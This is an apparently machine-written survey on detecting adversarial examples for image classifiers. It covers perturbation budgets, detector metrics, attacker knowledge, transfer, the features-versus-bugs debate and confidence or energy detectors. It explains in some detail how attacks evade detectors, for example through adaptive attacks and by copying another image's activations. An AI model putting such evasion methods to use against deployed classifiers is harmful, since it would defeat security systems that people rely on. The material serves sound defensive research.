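# Detecting adversarial examples: single responses, ensembles and repeated queries

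## Adversarial examples and how detectors are judged

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Getting a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly has proved very hard, and by 2017 many researchers had moved on to building detectors, which seemed easier. A detector is a rule that accepts an input or rejects it as suspect. Many detectors work from the classifier's response. Some look for oddities in a single response, some compare the responses of several models, and others put the same image through one model many times. How well a detector appears to perform depends heavily on the measure used and on how much the attacker knows.

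### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A classifier is a function that takes this list, $x$, and computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The label, $C(x)$, is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. If the logits for cat, dog and truck are 5, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the label is "cat" and the confidence is 93.6%. Confidence carries less information than the logits because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 15, 12 and 11, for example, would give the same probabilities.

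The experiments repeatedly use three image datasets. MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet, in its usual version, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers typically shrink to about 224 by 224 pixels. The choice of dataset can change how well a detector appears to work. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors and found that most of those that made an attacker's job harder on MNIST were much less effective on CIFAR-10.

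### What counts as adversarial

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example relative to a clean input $x$, one that nobody has altered to mislead the classifier. A second input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and the classifier mislabels $x'$, where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The definition assumes that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows, so the original label is still correct. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label, which is harder.

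Two groups found adversarial examples in 2013. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed them for deep neural networks, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first observation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) summarizes two surprising findings. On ImageNet, the altered images looked identical to the originals, and one altered image would often fool several classifiers with different designs or training data.

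The other group came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) made a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7, then attacked filters for malicious PDF files. With the filter set to block only 0.5% of legitimate files, 5 to 10 additions to a malicious file were almost always enough to get it past a linear classifier. The attacker needed the malware to keep working, but the file's appearance didn't matter. Adding to the file was also much easier than removing anything from it.

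Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes can have such large effects. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$. If every value moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. For a fixed budget $\epsilon$, this rise grows with the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With $m = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.031$, the score rises by about 9.5, whereas a gap of 3 between logits decided the label in the cat example. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel out. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 87% of the altered images and gave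 the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%, so a classifier can be confident even when it has been fooled.

### Distances and budgets

Most papers use one of two distances to measure the size of the perturbation $d = x' - x$. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |d_i|$. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}$, which combines the changes over the whole image.

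The most common budget is 8/255 under L∞. Image files commonly store each colour channel of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 (many papers write 0.031) therefore lets the attacker move every channel of every pixel up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. For example, if a purple pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker can set its red anywhere from 112 to 128, its green from 56 to 72 and its blue from 192 to 208. That allows 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 colours, and most people would call all of them the same purple.

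A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of $0.0314 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. An L2 budget, however, lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. A budget of 3.0 is enough to turn three pixels from black to white (nine values, each changing by 1, and $\sqrt{9} = 3$) or to move every value in the image by about 14/255. A result under one distance is therefore little guide to results under the other. L2 conventions also vary, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) normalises L2 by the number of pixels, which gives budgets like 0.005 that look tiny only because of the scaling.

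Real attackers have no reason to respect either limit. Someone disguising malware or holding an altered road sign up to a camera doesn't need to keep the L2 norm of the change small. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the limits. They argue that a precise limit makes a claim testable, and that a system that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. This seems right, but it means these experiments are much better for showing that a detector is bad than for showing that it is good.

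### The right label, or no label

There are two ways to handle a perturbed input. The system can give it the right label anyway, or it can refuse to label it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, puts both in the same form. For a plain classifier $f$, the robust risk at distance $\epsilon$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x}) \ne y\}\right]$$

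where $y$ is the true label and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The maximum is what makes this demanding: a single mislabelled point anywhere within the budget counts as a failure on that image. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this risk. A system with a detector has one extra output, ⊥, for "rejected", and the condition in braces becomes

$$f(x) \ne y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}$$

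A classifier with a detector succeeds on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every perturbed version. Rejecting the clean version counts as an error, because otherwise a system could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers attack the system as strongly as they can and report the accuracy that remains. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack can lower. The ten published CIFAR-10 classifiers that *Auto-ART* (2026) selected from a public leaderboard have robust accuracies between 43% and 71% at 8/255.

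### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and reject any input that scores above a threshold. Detectors are judged by their true-positive rate, the share of adversarial examples they reject, and their false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs they reject. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Accuracy alone doesn't show the trade-off between catching adversarial examples and rejecting clean inputs. On a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, a detector that catches 20% of the adversarial examples and never rejects a clean input scores 60%. A detector that catches all the adversarial examples but also rejects 80% of the clean inputs gets the same score, though it would be unusable. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask for the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, and preferably the full ROC curve, which plots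 one rate against the other as the threshold varies.

The area under that curve, or AUC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean input, so 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. It can also fall far below 50%. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) directly attacked a detector that rejects low-confidence inputs. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 2.7%, which means that adversarial examples got lower suspicion scores than clean images about 97% of the time.

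A respectable AUC can also mislead, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector had an AUC of 64.5% against one L2 attack on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 2.7% of the adversarial examples, fewer than rejecting 5% of all inputs at random would have caught.

The bypass rate is the percentage of adversarial examples accepted by the detector, counting only those that fool the classifier. At a given threshold, it equals 100% minus the true-positive rate on those examples. It differs from the attacker's success rate over all attempts. If half of all attempts fool the classifier and the detector accepts 40% of those, the bypass rate is 40%, but the attacker succeeds on 20% of attempts. A paper that reports only one of these figures can give a very different impression from a paper that reports only the other.

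How far an operator can trust an alarm depends on how common attacks are, as well as on these rates. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of clean inputs. Out of a million inputs, it would reject 950 of the 1,000 adversarial ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only 950 of its 50,900 alarms, or about 1.9%, would be correct. On a test set split evenly between clean and adversarial inputs, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

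Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% raises the share of correct alarms to about 9%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to reject fewer than 1 in 1,000 clean inputs while still catching 95% of the attacks. The 5% false-positive rate that many papers report is therefore high for a system that handles ordinary traffic, though it might be acceptable where a person reviews each rejected image.

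### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner test each detector against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. The second knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector or the exact training data. The third knows everything, including the parameters. A fixed attack is made without regard to the detector, while an adaptive attack is designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. Detectors often perform far worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones.

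NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or none, but may be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical.

Security research assumes a fully informed attacker. One reason is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, since designs leak and are hard to replace. The principle does allow small secrets. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness at each query meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker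 can work out the vector by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

The other reason to test against an informed attacker is that a defence that holds against one also holds against an unaware attacker, while the reverse does not follow. Random testing is no substitute, because a system that fails once in a billion inputs will pass a million random tests more than 99.9% of the time, and an attacker will search for the one failure. Carlini and Wagner included the unaware attacker in 2017 solely to show that some detectors failed even in that case. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues discouraged others from citing the paper to support such a test, and reported that the pair regretted not making their purpose explicit.

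### Transfer

An attacker without access to a model can make adversarial examples for a substitute model and submit them to the real target, hoping they fool both. The tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to also fool another is called transfer. Carlini and Wagner's second attacker relies on transfer, training a substitute the same way the defender trains the target but on separate data.

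How often adversarial examples transfer between networks varies widely. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used 1,000 ImageNet-style images to make untargeted adversarial examples for one network, ResNet-50, and tested them on other networks. A basic attack fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, the older VGG-16 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, only 7.5% of the time. An attack designed for transfer did slightly worse on ResNet-50 (97.5%) but reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on the transformer. These figures come from a budget of 16/255, twice the one worked through above. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), untargeted tests at 16/255 can overstate how well attacks transfer.

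Transfer attacks can also be used to check defences. Some defences only make adversarial examples hard to compute from the defended model, without removing them, an effect known as gradient masking. An attacker can avoid that computation by making the examples on a substitute model. If these examples succeed where a white-box attack failed, it is likely that the white-box attack missed adversarial examples that exist and that the defence is weaker than it looked.

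## What one response reveals about the input

Suppose a classifier labels an image "cat" with 93.6% confidence. The image could be an ordinary photograph of a cat, or a photograph of a dog whose pixel values an attacker has changed slightly. If both images produce the same label and confidence, no detector that uses only the label and confidence can tell them apart. Submitting the image again won't help unless the defender adds fresh randomness to each query, because a deterministic classifier always gives the same output for the same image.

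A detector built into the system can use the label, the confidence, the logits and the activations, which are the numbers that the network's intermediate layers compute. In a broad sense, all of these are part of the response.

Even the full set of logits cannot identify the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits, while ten logits stored as 32-bit numbers take up 320 bits. On average, there are at least $2^{24{,}256}$ possible images for each possible set of logits. Nearly all of those images are random noise, so this count doesn't prove that photographs of different things ever produce the same logits, or that an attacker could make them do so with a small change. Detection can still work when different inputs share a response, just as a thermometer reading of 39 °C is good evidence of a fever even though it has other possible causes. Detection depends on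 how often clean inputs and adversarial examples produce each response, and how much control an attacker has over those frequencies.

### Giving one image the activations of another

Attackers have a lot of control over how an image is represented. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) reports that, before deep networks became dominant, Tatu and colleagues had altered arbitrary pairs of images so that SIFT, a hand-designed way of describing images, gave nearly identical results for both. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues did something similar with the activations of deep networks.

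For each trial, the researchers took two photographs from different classes, a source and a guide. They looked for an image within 10/255 of the source under L∞ whose activations at a chosen layer were as close as possible to the guide's. They kept the network fixed, and the objective did not use class labels. The resulting image still looked like the source. In one example, the altered image shows a car, but its activations are almost identical to those of a photograph of a dog.

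Most of the tests used an ImageNet classifier called Caffenet and its last layer before the logits, which has 4,096 activations. At that layer, the distance from the altered image to the guide was on average 12% of the distance from the source to the guide. On 100 random pairs, Caffenet never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95 cases it gave the guide's. The other networks tested gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

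Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the altered images' activations looked unusual. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images. They fitted a statistical model to the activations of natural images near the guide, and the altered image fitted it about as well as the natural ones did. A test based on the directions to nearby points gave the same result. Attacks aimed only at the label produced activations that fitted poorly among their neighbours'. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) reports that after ordinary label attacks, the deep layers still hold recognisable information about the clean image. A detector that checks activations could therefore work well against ordinary attacks but miss one that imitates a guide.

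Sabour and colleagues did not test a detector, and they left open whether someone could train one to catch their images. At the targeted layer, the altered images' activations matched those of the guide image closely but not exactly. Activations in earlier layers still resembled those of the source image, so a detector that compares several layers would have more evidence to use. The method also worked less well on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, where it often needed changes large enough to leave visible traces of the guide.

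The cause is unclear. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, which explains how many tiny changes add up to a wrong label, doesn't explain these images well. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its straight-line approximation around the source, they could cut the distance to the guide by only about a fifth. Training may not be the main cause either. An untrained Caffenet with random orthonormal weights allowed matches just as close at that last layer (12%), compared with 26% for one with ordinary random weights.

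### Different pictures with the same logits

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) reversed the usual approach by holding the logits fixed and changing the picture.

Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image of $d$ values into $d$ outputs without losing information, uses the first outputs, one per class, as logits, and ignores the rest when choosing a label. For a 224 by 224 colour image and 1,000 classes, that leaves 149,528 outputs with no effect on the label. They took the logits from one image and the remaining outputs from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image. It had exactly the logits of the first image but looked like the second. On ImageNet, they could combine almost any image content with any set of 1,000 logits.

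The network was a competent classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet compared with 30.4% for the widely used ResNet-18. A search for images with matching logits revealed the same failure in a conventional network, ResNet-152, although the matches were approximate.

These images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because nothing limited the size of the change, and the evidence comes mostly from looking at the pictures. Still, the experiment shows that very little about an image's content can be inferred from its full set of logits. Neither this experiment nor the earlier one achieved an exact match with a small change, since Sabour and colleagues kept the change small but got approximate matches, and Jacobsen and colleagues got exact matches with no limit on the change.

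The network still contained the missing information. A second classifier trained only on the ignored outputs identified the class even more accurately than the logits did. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, which trains the logits to predict the label but does not require them to reflect all the evidence for it. They added a penalty for leaving class information in the ignored outputs. After training with this penalty, swapping those outputs between handwritten digits changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

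### Looking identical and being identical

A person may not see the perturbation, but a program can examine the pixel values directly. If a camera recorded only even pixel values, an attacker who raised one value by 1 would make an invisible change, but a program that checked for odd values would catch it. Real photographs have no rule this simple, but the example shows that a small perturbation budget does not by itself make detection impossible.

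What limits detection is how much the two kinds of input overlap statistically. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a clean input is the image $x$, and let $Q(x)$ be the probability that a particular attacker's adversarial example is $x$. A detector rejects every image in some set $R$. Its false-positive rate is the sum of $P(x)$ over $R$, and its true-positive rate is the sum of $Q(x)$ over $R$. Therefore

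$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \sum_{x \in R} \big[Q(x) - P(x)\big] \le \sum_{x:\,Q(x) > P(x)} \big[Q(x) - P(x)\big] = \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

The inequality holds because the sum on the right includes every positive difference and no negative ones. That sum is the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no image has positive probability under both. Since $P$ and $Q$ each add up to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel, so the distance also equals half the sum of $|Q(x) - P(x)|$ over all images.

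The best possible detector rejects exactly the images that are more likely under $Q$ than under $P$, which makes the two sides equal. A detector that rejects images at random can't do better, because rejecting $x$ with probability $r(x)$ only multiplies each difference by a number between 0 and 1.

Now suppose the detector has only the response, $T(x)$. It has to treat all images with the same response alike. The probability of a response $t$ is the total probability of the images that produce it, so positive and negative differences within each group cancel out before the detector can use them:

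$$\mathrm{TV}(P_T, Q_T) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_t \Big| \sum_{x:\,T(x) = t} \big[Q(x) - P(x)\big] \Big| \le \frac{1}{2} \sum_x \big|Q(x) - P(x)\big| = \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

A test that uses only the response can therefore never beat the best test on the pixels, and it may do much worse. Here is an invented case with four images and two responses:

| Image | Response | Share of clean inputs | Share of adversarial examples | Difference |
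|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, 94% | 40% | 10% | −30 points |
| 2 | cat, 94% | 10% | 50% | +40 points |
| 3 | cat, 60% | 40% | 10% | −30 points |
| 4 | cat, 60% | 10% | 30% | +20 points |

With access to the pixels, the best detector rejects images 2 and 4. It catches 80% of the adversarial examples and rejects 20% of the clean inputs, so the gap is 60 points and the total variation distance is 0.6. With the response alone, the detector can't separate image 1 from image 2, or image 3 from image 4. The model gives the 94% response to 50% of clean inputs and 60% of adversarial examples, so the best possible gap is 10 points. Rejecting low-confidence answers catches 40% of the adversarial examples and rejects 50% of the clean inputs, which is worse than rejecting half of all inputs at random.

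If the distance between the response distributions is 0.1, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate can catch at most 15% of the adversarial examples. Repeated queries to a deterministic classifier don't raise that limit.

Conversely, if a detector really catches 95% of an attacker's examples at a 5% false-positive rate, the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.9. This holds only for that attacker, since a new attack means a new $Q$. We can conclude little from a detector that does badly, because a better rule might exist. Nobody knows $P$ or $Q$ for real photographs, so in practice researchers can't compute the limit. They can only look for reasons why the responses to clean inputs and adversarial examples would be alike or different.

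### Patterns that people don't notice

An attack may work by adding the same evidence that the classifier learned to use to recognise clean images of the wrong class. In that case, the classifier's response to an adversarial example should look ordinary. If the attack instead exploits a flaw in one particular trained network, the response is more likely to be odd.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks often do the first of these. They define a feature as any function $f$ that computes a number from an image. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

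$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if that remains true after the worst perturbation $\delta$ allowed by the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A fragile, or "non-robust", feature helps a classifier predict the label, but stops helping when an attacker can make small changes to the input. For example, suppose one pixel value is 0.5 above average in 90% of cat pictures and 0.5 below average in 90% of dog pictures. A second value is 0.01 above average in every cat picture and 0.01 below average in every dog picture. A classifier trained only for accuracy does best by relying on the second value, because it is always right. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, about 0.031, can move the second value to the other side of average in every picture, and can't do this to the first value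 in any picture.

Networks readily take shortcuts. Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position indicated which digit it was. A standard network made no errors on the training images. They then removed the pixel from the test images, and the network got 73.8% of them wrong, although the digits were as legible as before.

That pixel was planted. To find out whether ordinary photographs naturally contain fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard classifier gave it a chosen wrong label. They then relabeled each image with that wrong label, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

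A person who learned from such a set would learn nonsense, but the new classifier got 63.3% of the test images right when the wrong labels were random. Guessing would score 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. In a harder version, every image of a class got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled as horses. A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would then call the test dogs horses and be wrong every time. The new classifier still scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% in the harder version, against 96.6% for normal training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively.

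The natural explanation is that the perturbations contained real but invisible patterns of the new class. This would also explain transfer, because networks trained separately on similar data would learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on five network designs. Designs that learned more from the mislabelled images were more likely to misclassify adversarial examples made on the original network.

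Part of the result may instead come from faint traces of ordinary, robust features in the perturbations. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. They are much less likely to explain the result in the harder version, where the strong visible features all point to the wrong answer.

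### Some adversarial examples are just flaws

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. The objective was to fool one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random starts, still gave the right answer. These examples fooled their target about as often as ordinary ones but hardly ever transferred to a newly trained network.

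Nakkiran then repeated the harder mislabelling experiment with both kinds of example, giving each image the label of the next class in the list. A classifier would do well on the correct test labels if it had learned the invisible patterns, and on test labels shifted by one class in the same way if it had learned the visible shapes.

| Adversarial examples used for training | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
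|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new classifier learned almost nothing about the correct labels from the non-transferring examples, so those examples contained no useful patterns. It did learn something from the ordinary ones, but under L∞ the visible shapes influenced it more than the invisible patterns did. The strength of the effect that Ilyas and colleagues found evidently depends on the attack.

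Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Its images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), a simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A large network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its classification of almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

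Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause of adversarial examples. They also pointed out that, as their theory predicts, the examples that failed to transfer to other models were the ones that were useless as training data.

For each successful adversarial example, Crawford and colleagues ran the clean and altered images through four more networks trained in the same way and measured how far the average output moved. They divided this by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks also respond as if the class had changed, while a score near 0 means that they hardly respond. They call an example with a score near 0 an adversarial bug, meaning a flaw in the one network under attack.

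For a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of the successful examples scored below 0.10 at a budget of 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are easy to reach with tiny changes, but a standard attack with a larger budget mostly uses fragile features. For a network trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels (adversarial training), 36.6% of the successful examples at 8/255 were bugs.

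The two weaknesses also respond differently to changes in training. One training method favours solutions in which small changes to the network's weights barely affect its errors. This method reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average change needed to manipulate fragile features stayed at 0.013. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to adversarial examples made with a budget of 16/255. Ordinary examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples designed not to transfer to other networks kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original label. Such non-transferring examples, called bugs, are thus unstable, and other networks label them differently, which gives a defender two signs to look for. But at 8/255, the most common budget, an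 ordinary attack on a standard network produces almost no bugs. Its examples are about as stable as clean images, and similar networks also get them wrong, so neither sign is much help in detecting them.

### Features or artefacts

A pattern that predicts labels may still not be a real feature of cats or dogs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that a network can also learn to associate a label with a meaningless mark that someone planted in the training images. They argue that a real feature should be useful no matter how the network is trained. They extracted fragile and robust features from ordinary classifiers trained on labelled images, then used each set to train networks in four ways.

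Li and colleagues compared four ways of training networks. One was the usual training on labels. The other three learn from images without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches or removing added noise. Li and colleagues then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the class from what each network had learned, as a fraction of the score with the original images. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, robust features kept 0.791 of the original score and fragile features only 0.307. With label training alone, the two were almost level in Ilyas and colleagues' results, at 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples transferred well between different designs trained on labels but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

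This is good evidence that fragile features depend on how a network learns. It doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues' accuracy figures, since their claim was about classifiers trained on labels. Much of the remaining disagreement is over what "real" should mean. That disagreement hardly matters for detecting attacks on an ordinary classifier, because such a classifier relies on these patterns to classify clean images, whether or not another kind of network would.

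Li and colleagues raise a more damaging objection to the other half of the theory. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a training set containing mainly robust features, and reported that normal training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. Li and colleagues found much less robustness under stronger attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the classifier's robust accuracy was 42.2% at a perturbation budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network reached 61.6% at the larger budget. They found that the classifier was again using fragile features, which the supposedly robust images still contained. Removing these features from a dataset is evidently much harder than it first seemed.

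Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, suggests that some of these patterns may be artefacts, by-products of how a system records or processes information. A lens flare, for example, is an artefact of the camera. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon, a ripple that the mathematics produces beside a sharp edge when someone reconstructs a signal from a limited number of waves. Artefacts can help with prediction (you can work out roughly where the sun is from a flare), but scientists usually treat them as obstacles to understanding.

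Buckner connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Something is grue if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald found so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", yet only the second seems a sensible basis for prediction. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice the properties that were useful to track. Buckner points out that this gives people a reason to trust the patterns they notice, but no reason to think that the patterns they miss are useless. A network may be detecting a real pattern that people cannot perceive, for instance in protein folding. Accuracy on test data can't settle whether the pattern is real, because a network that relied on a dependable artefact would also score well.

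Buckner goes too far in calling the conclusion unavoidable that the features behind adversarial examples are not just overfitting to noise in a training set, because overfitting to noise causes the adversarial examples in Nakkiran's black and white images. The distinction between features and artefacts is still useful, but nobody has yet shown how to apply it to a given pattern in a given network.

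### Attribution maps

An attribution map is meant to highlight the pixels that most influenced the classifier's answer, often by calculating how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the classifier labels an image "cat" and the map highlights something that is plainly not a cat, a person might suspect an attack.

However, a region can influence the model's output without having been altered. A map could highlight the same ear in a clean image and in an altered one. An L∞ perturbation can also change every pixel, so there may be no particular region to look for.

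A map can contain information that the logits lack, since two images with identical logits may have different maps. But the map is still calculated from the pixels, so the same total variation limit applies, and an attacker can also try to imitate the map. Sabour and colleagues altered an image of a car so that 4,096 activations were simultaneously close to those of a dog image. A map that attributes the answer to the units of a late layer, instead of to pixels, would be nearly the same for the altered car as for the dog.

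Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a classifier relies on fragile features, no explanation can be both faithful to the classifier and meaningful to people. A faithful map has to include patterns that look like noise, even when the image is clean, and a method that tidies the map will hide some of what produced the answer. Whether a map looks sensible or noisy is therefore weak evidence of whether somebody has altered the image.

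## How detectors score a single input

For many detectors, the defender can set the threshold on the suspicion score using only clean images. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the defender scores a few thousand clean images and sets the threshold at the value that 5% of the scores exceed. This requires no knowledge of the attack, but it controls only the false-positive rate. Other detectors learn the score or the threshold from adversarial examples, and may do much worse against attacks missing from their training data.

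Three attacks recur in the tests. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a quick attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear account of adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches more thoroughly for the change within the budget that most increases the classifier's error. Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and lets the attacker set how confident the classifier should be in that label. FGSM is the weakest of the three, so detecting it alone is weak evidence that a detector works.

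### Confidence and energy

The score that takes the least computation is the classifier's confidence. The detector rejects an input if the highest probability is below a threshold, on the assumption that a fooled classifier will give its wrong label a low probability. This assumption fails when the attacker continues the attack after the label has changed. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) tested a confidence detector against the C&W attack. On ImageNet, raising the attack's confidence setting from 0 to 8 hardly changed the size of the perturbation but made detection much worse. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC fell to around 50% or below as the setting rose.

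Confidence depends only on the gaps between the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also depends on their overall level. They designed it for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The score, called energy, is

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{Z(x)_i / T}$$

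where $T$, the temperature, is usually 1. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the energy is −5.07. For logits of 15, 12 and 11 it is −15.07, although the confidence is 93.6% in both cases. The detector rejects inputs with high energy, so it would be more suspicious of the first.

In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number had similar confidences (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11). Liu and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, then tested images from six other datasets. On average, the confidence detector wrongly accepted 51.0% of these images and the energy detector 33.0%. Further training on unrelated photographs, with a penalty if their energy was too low, cut the energy detector's rate to 3.3%.

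Training tends to lower the energy of familiar images because it raises the logit of the correct class, which usually dominates the sum in the energy formula. But adding the same amount to every logit lowers the energy by that amount without changing the probabilities or the training loss. Ordinary training therefore doesn't guarantee that energy is aligned with how probable an input is, although Liu and colleagues argue that it is.

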